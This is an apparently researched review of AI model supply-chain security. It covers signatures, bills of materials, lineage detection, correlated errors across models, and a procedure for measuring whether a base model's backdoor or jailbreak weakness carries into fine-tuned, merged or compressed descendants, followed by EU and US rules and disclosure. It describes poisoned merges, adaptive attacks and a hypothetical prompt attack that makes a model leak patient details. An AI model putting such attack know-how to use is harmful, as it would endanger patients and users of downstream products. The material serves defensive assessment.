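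PickleBall rejects fewer harmless models because it builds a separate list of approved functions from each library's code. It rejected every malicious file in its test, but there were only 84, and Kellas and colleagues warn that an attacker might still find a harmful combination of approved functions.

### Signatures

A signature lets users check that a file hasn't changed since its publisher signed it. As *Sentry* (2025) explains, the signing software computes a *hash*, a short code that depends on the file's whole content, and signs that code. A signature doesn't show that the file was safe when it was signed.

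Some publishers sign their models, but few users check the signatures automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but operators have to set up checks themselves when they download a model to run. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) adds that publishers on open model sites rarely sign a whole release. An attacker can then change an unsigned template or settings file without altering the signed weights.

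Quantization creates another gap, because a signature on the original weights doesn't cover a compressed copy that someone else made. An outsider could check the copy by repeating the compression and comparing the results. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models and found that none recorded enough detail for this check.

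Better records would solve much of the problem. For four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai worked out the missing settings and reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly. A match shows only that the file was compressed from the original weights without tampering, so this check would not detect a backdoor already in those weights.

### Bills of materials and lineage

An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what went into a model, such as its datasets and licence. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate one for each of 97,940 models. Their average completeness score was 54 out of 100, and the highest was 69. Only 39% listed datasets, and 10% included a safety assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 0.2% had a meaningful one.

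The tool itself probably caused some of the gaps, since it didn't find a statement of intended use for any of the models. An investigator also couldn't use the scores to judge how traceable a model is, because none of the individual fields that Erfan and colleagues report names the parent model.

When nobody has recorded a model's parent, an investigator can look for it in the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that samples weights from the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so a fine-tuned model stays similar to its parent. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a similarity of 0.998 to its original and 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape. In a small test, the tool combined this measure with three others and identified the right parent for all 13 derived models, with no false matches.

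The tool can also estimate a merged model's recipe, meaning the share each parent contributed. In the earlier two-weight example, merging a clean parent (1.4, 1.0) with a poisoned parent (1.4, 1.6) gave (1.4, 1.3). The second weight is halfway between the parents' values, so each parent contributed half. The tool does the same calculation with about 500,000 sampled weights. For one merge with a published recipe, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true shares.

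This method can't detect distillation, because a student model doesn't have to share any weights with its teacher. The tool's reference collection contains only 37 base models. It might link the hospital's letter-writer to Llama, but it would miss the medical model in between unless someone had added it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to recover whole family trees, including the models in between, without access to the weights. It uses the probabilities that each model assigns to selected texts, because a child model inherits its parent's close fit to the parent's training examples.

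## When many deployed models fail on the same cases

A lineage record shows which models have a common parent, but not whether they fail on the same cases. Shared failures matter to anyone who depends on having alternatives. If one company's screening software wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may still get an interview elsewhere, unless the other companies' software makes the same mistake. In that case the applicant would get no interviews, even if every system were accurate on average.

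In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) define *algorithmic monoculture* as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They proved that this can make the group's decisions worse overall, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than what each member would use alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that the shared system could itself combine several algorithms. This arrangement did best in the paper's simulations, but combining algorithms helps only if they make different mistakes.

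### The joint-failure ratio

Suppose three systems each err on 10% of cases. If their errors are independent, all three fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. If they err on exactly the same cases, all three fail together on 10%. Testing each system separately would show a 10% error rate in both situations.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measure the difference with a ratio:

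```
joint-failure ratio  =  share of cases on which every system fails  /  product of the systems' failure rates
```

Independent errors would give a ratio of 1. In the example, the ratio can reach 100. Bommasani and colleagues call the harm *outcome homogenization*, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every system.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, using three systems on each of eleven datasets. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. On one set of photographs of facial expressions, the systems failed on 28.3%, 34.3% and 38.8% of images. Multiplying these rates gives the 3.8% expected if failures were independent, but all three failed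 on 15.2%, about four times as many.

The ratio is a poor way to compare datasets, because accurate systems can reach much higher values. On a set of spoken commands, three systems had failure rates of 1.5%, 1.5% and 4.3%, and all three failed on 0.2% of the commands, which gives a ratio of about 200. Yet when the best system failed, the other two both failed as well only about 13% of the time, compared with 54% for the photographs. The 13% and 54% figures are more useful for judging whether a backup system would help.

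Toups and colleagues also followed the systems from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, only 10% of its improvement was on cases that both other systems got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of its earlier errors. Amazon's system for judging review sentiment corrected 78 of these cases in one year and began to fail on 78 others.

### Shared data and shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test whether systems that share parts fail together more often. They trained simple classifiers on credit and census records, using either the same examples for all the classifiers or separate examples from the same source. Using the same examples usually raised the ratio but barely changed the error rates.

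The results for shared base models were mixed. In two tasks with photographs of celebrities, classifiers trained from scratch had a higher ratio than classifiers built on CLIP, a public image model. The researchers suspect that the classifiers trained from scratch learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training data kept the classifiers built on it from doing the same.

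Among the classifiers that shared a base, training only a new last layer led to more joint failure than full fine-tuning, for both images and text. Attacks also transfer best between models that differ only in their last layer. For text, updating only the bias terms left 99.92% of the weights unchanged but gave about the same ratio as updating every weight, so the number of shared weights is a poor guide to how often systems will fail together.

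### Language models with the same wrong answers

Multiple-choice questions allow a finer test, because two models can both be wrong but choose different answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
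|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

On the Hugging Face data, agreement was 6.6 points higher for two models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for two with the same architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different developers. When both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression predicts about 5 points more agreement on Hugging Face and 14 on HELM. Having the same developer added only 2 points on HELM. A company that buys the best model from each of two developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

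Shared errors also distort tests that use one model to judge another. A judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. In this study, judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own developer.

For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a hiring market in which every firm has the same vacancy and interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

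However, the 20% doesn't measure error, because twenty perfect models would all choose the same quarter of applicants and leave the other 75% without an interview. In a fuller simulation, where each firm could hire one person, the firms that used language models hired best when they used the newest model from each developer, although those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model.

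### Correlated forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

The questions had already been resolved, some as early as 2019, so the models might have seen the answers in training. Spiro flagged 154 questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Leaving these out raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78. This check would miss answers that leaked to only one or two of the models.

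A bigger problem is the definition of error, which is the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). Both models' errors contain the same outcome, and this alone makes them correlate. Suppose half of the questions resolve as yes, and two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast has a variance of 0.083, so

```
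correlation of errors  =  0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083)  =  0.75
```

Two forecasters with nothing in common would thus show the same 0.74 correlation as Claude and Gemini. The models may well share mistaken beliefs, but these correlations can't establish that. A better test would be to correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no. Spiro also cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison is fair only if the earlier research defined error the same way.

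Scoring each answer as right or wrong avoids this problem. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) used that method and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model. N forecasters with correlation ρ are usually treated as equivalent to N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone, which was right 70.2% of the time.

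Using different models improves reliability, but by less than it would if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a test of programs written by twelve models, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half of the reliability gain that independent errors would have allowed.

### What counts as independent

Models can fail together because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 20 of 100 questions are hard, and three models each get a hard question wrong half the time, independently of one another, and never miss an easy one. Each model errs on 10% of questions overall, so multiplying their error rates gives an expected joint failure rate of 0.1%. But all three miss a hard question with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%, so they fail together on 2.5% of all questions. That is 25 times the expected rate, even though no model's errors influence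 another's.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, build their objection on this point. Garg and Raghavan had each co-written one of the earlier studies that it challenges or builds on. They reanalysed the two leaderboards with a formula from exam design:

```
probability of a correct answer  =  Φ( a × model's ability + d )
```

Here d is how easy the question is, a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns any number into a probability. Only agreement beyond what this formula predicts counts as excess. Allowing for difficulty shrank the excess correlations considerably and made some slightly negative.

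The result also depends on which models the analyst includes, because the formula estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If three sibling models miss the same ten questions and the data include no other models, those questions appear hard. Adding five unrelated models that answer them correctly makes the failure appear specific to the siblings. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation, but it appeared as they added other developers' models. They also prove that a flexible enough definition of independence can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise analysts to justify their choice of baseline and models, try several, and investigate when the results differ.

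Their objection is convincing about the causes of joint failure but matters less for its consequences, as Toups and colleagues had already argued. An applicant whom every system rejects is no better off because the résumé was hard to read. Difficulty also depends on the person or model answering, and a question may be hard for current models because they learned from similar data. In one set of faces, joint failures were more common when human labellers disagreed, but all the systems also failed on some faces that most labellers found clear. Toups and colleagues could have explained the commercial systems' joint failures by difficulty alone only by assuming that about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as error-prone as average.

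### What shared errors can show about inheritance

Unrelated models also agree, so an investigator has to find out how much more often related models do. In the regression on the Hugging Face data, a typical pair with different developers and architectures chose the same wrong answer 39.8% of the time. Sharing an architecture raised this to 47.4%. Random choice accounts for 12.7 points of that 47.4%. Of the remaining 34.7 points, only 7.6, about a fifth, are associated with shared architecture. This is at best a rough guide to inheritance, because two models can have the same architecture without sharing any weights.

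On HELM, when a Llama 3.2 model that handles images and a Llama 3.1 language model both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which fits their family relationship. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Agreement this close is a good reason to compare the two models' origins, but it can't show whether one came from the other or both came from a third.

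After allowing for difficulty, Jo and colleagues still found two clusters among the Hugging Face models, which matched the models' contributors and families better than their strengths in particular subjects. They conclude that some monoculture exists among these models, but that the HELM models are too alike to determine whether it exists there too.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, also account for wrong answers that many models tend to give. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often wrong answers to a question would coincide in any case. They then compared the structure of the models' ordinary chat responses by testing how well the texts compressed together. Pairs with less similar structure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, though the average correlation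 was only −0.22. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for variety on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable random groups. A company could use this method to choose a second model without knowing either model's lineage.

Changing the models and measuring joint failure again would give stronger evidence about inheritance. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) did this for attacks in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*. They found that fewer distinct attacks could fool most of a group of digit classifiers after they had all learned from one teacher.

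### Reducing joint failure

None of these studies tested whether adversarial training makes models fail together less often. Spiro suggests training models adversarially to reduce the correlation between them, but didn't test the idea.

Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) analysed a related problem mathematically in *Monoculture Robust Learning*. In this problem, a developer trains several classifiers from one dataset for different firms. Whether retraining makes the classifiers fail on different cases depends on why they fail.

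One cause is missing data. Suppose a group makes up 0.1% of the population. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing nobody from that group. Every classifier trained on such a dataset may reject the group's qualified members, however often the developer retrains. With 5,000 people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7%. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case only more independent data can remove this kind of failure.

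The other cause is chance in the training itself, such as the random starting weights. Here retraining on the same data can help. Their theorem covers training methods whose answer on a given case rarely changes when a new dataset replaces the old one and the random choices stay the same. If the answer changes with probability at most ρ, and a single classifier errs on the case with probability q below one half, then for most datasets

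```
probability that all k classifiers fail  ≤  (2q + √ρ)^k
```

With q = 5%, ρ = 0.01% and three classifiers, the limit is 0.11³, or 0.13%, and it holds for at least 99% of datasets. Training methods this stable need a lot of data, so Cohen and colleagues usually prefer to give each classifier its own part of a larger dataset.

A shared base model is another reason products can fail on the same cases. Suppose one base model in ten has a blind spot that makes all its descendants fail on a certain case, while descendants of the other nine always get it right. Three products built on separately trained bases then have a 0.1% chance of all failing, compared with 10% for three built on the same base. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random choices doesn't help, but fine-tuning on different data might if the data covers the case. Without such data, a company that wants a backup for a product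 built on Llama needs one with a different base. It should also test both products on the same cases, since separately trained models can still have the same blind spot.

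## How to design an assessment of defect propagation

An assessment of defect propagation should show how much of a base model's defect reaches a particular product, and how often the product would have failed anyway. The hospital's letter-writer can serve as an example. The hospital fine-tuned it from a medical model, which another company had merged from two versions of Llama 3. Suppose one of those versions has a known weakness to crafted prompts. (The success rates for this example are invented.)

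### The procedure

1. Record the lineage. The assessor lists every parent model, dataset, merge and compression between the base model and the product, with exact versions. Without this list, the assessor might test the wrong parent or compare the product with an unrecognised relative. For example, using Vicuna 7B, a descendant of Llama 2, as the unrelated model in a test of Llama 2 could make an inherited weakness look like a coincidence.

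2. Name the defect and the threat model. One version is "The letter-writer reveals another patient's details when a user adds up to 20 crafted tokens, and the attacker has the base model's weights but can only send text to the product." The assessor also decides in advance what counts as a success and what result would stop a release. Otherwise, two teams can report a "transfer success rate" and mean different things by it, as researchers have already done.

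3. Measure the defect upstream. Suppose the attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests to the base model. Without that figure, a 40% success rate on the letter-writer could mean that the weakness had halved or doubled. The assessor should develop the attack on one set of requests and measure it on another. Requests chosen because the attack worked on them would make the base model look weaker than it is, and the later drop look larger.

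4. Measure it again after every transformation. Suppose the success rate is 30% after the merge and 40% after the hospital's fine-tuning. Someone who tested only the base model and the letter-writer would see the rate halve and might credit the fine-tuning, which actually made it worse. Each stage needs both the original attack and a new one designed for that stage. The original attack shows whether the old weakness survives, and the new one shows how easy the model is to attack now. The two rates can differ widely, as they did for Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

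5. Compare the result with a control model. Without one, the assessor would blame the base model for failures that come from the fine-tuning data or that most models have.

6. Report reach separately from survival. Multiplying a 40% success rate by a million downloads doesn't give a number of victims, or even of vulnerable products.

### Choosing the control

A control should differ from the suspect model only in the suspected source of the defect. The choice of control therefore depends on the route by which the defect may have spread.

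| Route | Control |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | An unrelated base model fine-tuned on the same data |
| Poisoned data | The same model trained without the poisoned examples |
| Distillation | A student trained on the same prompts without the teacher |
| Merging | The same merge with a clean version of the suspect parent |
| Quantization | The uncompressed model |
| Agent pipeline | The same questions without the injected error |

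The control for fine-tuning is the least exact. Ideally it would be a copy of the base model without the defect, but usually only the base model's developer could make one. An unrelated base model can be used instead, but it also differs in size, abilities and post-training, any of which could affect the result. Testing several unrelated models shows how much the result depends on which one is used.

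Comparing the product with the control helps test whether the defect was inherited, which is a narrower question than whether the product is safe. If the attack succeeds on 40% of requests to the letter-writer and 15% of requests to the control, the 25-point difference is evidence of inheritance, but patients are still exposed to the full 40% success rate.

### What 40 against 15 shows

If each model received 100 independent trials, the usual 95% interval for the difference is

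```
0.40 − 0.15  ±  1.96 × √( 0.40 × 0.60 / 100  +  0.15 × 0.85 / 100 )  =  0.25 ± 0.12
```

or about 13 to 37 percentage points. Chance in the trials is therefore an unlikely explanation for the whole difference, but the size of the difference remains uncertain. An assessor can also estimate the share of the weakness that survived:

```
share surviving  =  (descendant − control) / (base − control)  =  (40 − 15) / (80 − 15)  =  38%
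```

With 100 trials on the base model as well, the interval for this share is about 22% to 55%. The formula assumes that the base model would have failed 15% of the time without the defect, which nobody can check directly.

The calculation changes if the assessor sends the same 100 prompts to both models. The results then come in pairs, and the interval depends on how many prompts worked on only one model:

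```
standard error  =  √( a + c − (a − c)² / n ) / n
```

Here n is the number of prompts, a is the number that worked only on the descendant, and c is the number that worked only on the control. The difference is 25 points in every row below.

| Worked on both | Only on the descendant | Only on the control | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 0 | 17 to 33 |
| 12 | 28 | 3 | 15 to 35 |
| 6 | 34 | 9 | 13 to 37 |
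| 0 | 40 | 15 | 11 to 39 |

Chance alone would produce an overlap of six, so that row gives the same interval as separate prompts. In practice, some prompts are stronger than others against most models, which raises the overlap and narrows the interval. Using the same prompts also prevents one model from getting an easier set by luck. An assessor who treats paired results as independent will usually report an interval that is too wide, which is a fairly harmless mistake.

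A more serious mistake is to count repeated prompts as independent trials. If the 100 trials were ten prompts sent ten times each, the correct interval could be more than twice as wide. The interval also leaves out random variation in training, which changed the results when Cao and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning runs. An assessor with the resources should therefore fine-tune both the descendant and the control several times.

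### Why a weak attack proves little

Suppose the attack had succeeded on only 5 of 100 requests to the base model. If the weakness survived completely, the descendant would also fail about 5 times. If the control failed once, the difference would be 4 percentage points, with an interval of roughly −1 to 9. The assessor would report no significant difference even though the descendant had inherited the full weakness.

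If an attack fails in all 100 trials, its true success rate is probably between 0 and 3%, but this estimate applies only to that attack. More trials would narrow that range, but they wouldn't help if the attack no longer fits the model. Fine-tuning can stop one particular string of tokens from working and leave the underlying weakness in place. An adaptive search can then still succeed, as it did against the defended Llama model that had resisted nearly all of Chen, Peng and colleagues' fixed attacks.

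A finding of no transfer is more convincing if the same attack, with the same settings, reliably breaks a model known to have the defect. The assessor should also give an adaptive attacker a stated number of attempts on the descendant, and report the largest surviving share consistent with the data.

### Auditing the whole chain

The procedure tests the intermediate models as well as the base model and the finished application, which is unusual. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that current audits mostly examine either the base model or the application. Studies of the parts in between, such as safety filters or standing instructions, usually vary one part and hold the others fixed. Neumann and Singh call the combined effect of all the parts a *cascade* and want auditors to examine it directly.

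In their example, an employee tells a workplace mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company receives a formal report about a moment of stress. Testing the language model alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it responded sensibly to its input. Testing the whole chatbot might reveal the escalation, but not which part caused it.

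Neumann and Singh give three reasons why such chains are hard to audit. Components can affect each other in ways that don't appear when an auditor tests them separately. Each company usually sees only the components it runs. And the chain can change while it runs, especially when an agent chooses its own tools. Publishing a model's weights solves only part of the problem, since the filters and services around an open model can remain hidden.

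The argument about where to look is persuasive, but the chatbot is hypothetical and the paper doesn't measure how often audits miss a cascade. It proposes research directions, such as tracking data at each handover and testing safety components under different configurations, rather than a finished method. The experiments on agent pipelines provide better evidence that the intermediate steps matter, since a false figure became much harder to detect once an analyst had used it in calculations.

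Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of components grows. A system with six optional components has 64 configurations, or 6,400 runs at 100 trials each. Removing one component at a time needs only seven configurations, counting the complete system, but can miss the effect of redundant components. If two filters both block an attack, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that neither is needed. A reasonable compromise is to remove components one at a time, then remove pairs that do similar jobs. For agent pipelines, a fitted model such as REPA can help the auditor choose which combinations to try first.

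### Practical objections

An assessor without access to a base model's weights can still send prompts to the model and to the product built on it, but can't run gradient-based attacks or examine activations. The results apply to an attacker with the same limited access, and may understate what someone with stolen weights could do. The developer can also replace a hosted model between tests, so the assessor needs to record the model version and date for each test.

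Undisclosed lineage is harder to work around. An assessor who has both models' weights may be able to identify the parent by comparing them, but this isn't possible if the product is available only as a service. In that case the assessor can report how often the product fails and how that compares with other models, but shouldn't call the defect inherited.

The hospital's chain has three models to test, counting only the suspect version of Llama 3, and two controls for the later stages bring the total to five. An adaptive attack with 100 tasks and up to 800 attempts per task, the limit Chen, Peng and colleagues used, could take 400,000 attempts across all five. Detecting smaller effects takes more tasks. An assessor needs about 250 independent trials on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 25% and 15%. An assessor can reduce the number of attempts by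 running the original attack at every stage and the adaptive search only on the base model, the product and any stage where the rate changes sharply.

The most difficult objection is that nobody may be responsible for the adapted model in the middle of the chain. The company that merged the medical model controls neither Llama nor the letter-writer, and it may have stopped maintaining its model. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, treats fine-tuners as a separate group from model providers, integrators and deployers. But according to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the European Commission's July 2025 guidance treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of the modified model only if the change is substantial. A small company that makes a light adaptation may therefore have few duties as a model provider, even if its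 adaptation weakened the safeguards.

### What the rules require

The main EU and US documents on the subject require or encourage parts of this procedure, but none of the provisions described below requires anyone to measure how much of a defect carries over from one model to the next.

The EU AI Act has separate duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. The article comes closest to addressing propagation when it mentions pre-trained components, because a developer can't ignore a backdoor merely because it came with the base model. The article doesn't include a method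 of testing for backdoors, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. Article 15 of the Act instead covers errors and faults under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. The distinction matters for compliance because an amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, treats a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of digital products.

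The same regulation postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was that technical standards weren't ready. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

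*Article 25*, in the European Commission's current text, applies from the same dates. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it access for testing, which would help an assessor with the upstream measurement. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not become high-risk, and it covers only failures the provider already knows about. Separately, the maker of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it must agree in writing on the information and access the maker needs.

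The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Article 53 requires providers to give downstream developers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations. The minimum list in Annex XII includes the model's intended tasks, design, licence and training data, but not its robustness results or known weaknesses. The provider must document its test results, but has to show them only to the authorities, and only on request. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption therefore covers many of the models that other people are most likely to modify.

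The Act defines systemic risk partly as harm that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". Under Article 55, providers of models that pose this risk must carry out adversarial testing of those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The article doesn't mention testing models or systems derived from them.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter recognises that risk assessment should consider the software around a model, as far as the provider can reasonably foresee it, and that it is important to cooperate with people who modify the model. It also suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning. These provisions could support a propagation test, but they don't specify one. Following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that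 a provider complies with the Act, because only an official harmonised standard can create that presumption.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an edition of its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning in March 2025. The taxonomy classifies attacks by life cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, and it covers supply-chain attacks. An assessor can use its terms to write a threat model, but it is a voluntary reference on terminology and doesn't require anyone to run a test. China's framework calls for an assessment of flaw propagation more directly than any of these documents, but it doesn't specify a measurement.

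### Telling the makers of related models

When an assessor finds a defect that survives, other developers may need to know about it. Models have no equivalent of the dependency graph for software packages, so the assessor has no complete list of developers to tell. The assessor can notify the base model's developer and the developers of any recorded descendants, but will probably miss many others.

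The control results help assessors decide who else should be told about the defect. If the attack also succeeds on 15% of requests to an unrelated model, that model's developer needs a report too. In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed standard flaw reports for AI, legal protection for the researchers who submit them, and shared infrastructure for sending each report to all the developers it might concern.

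The EU's incident rules cover only part of this. Under *Article 55*, reports of serious incidents go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and sometimes to national authorities. The article has no provision for passing them to other developers, and the information is subject to confidentiality rules. The code of practice partly fills this gap, because Samwald and colleagues ask companies that sign it to consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, along with relevant information from the AI Office. A weakness that a tester finds before it causes harm might not count as an incident or a near miss.

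A useful report identifies the exact model files and the threat model, and gives the attack's success rates on the base model, each descendant and the control. It does not need to include a working attack. Neumann and Singh warn that details of safety measures can help attackers, and suggest controlled disclosure. Controlled disclosure is especially important for open models, because publishing the attack exposes every copy that nobody has updated. The assessor can give the base model's developer the full details first, and send developers of descendants a test that detects the weakness.
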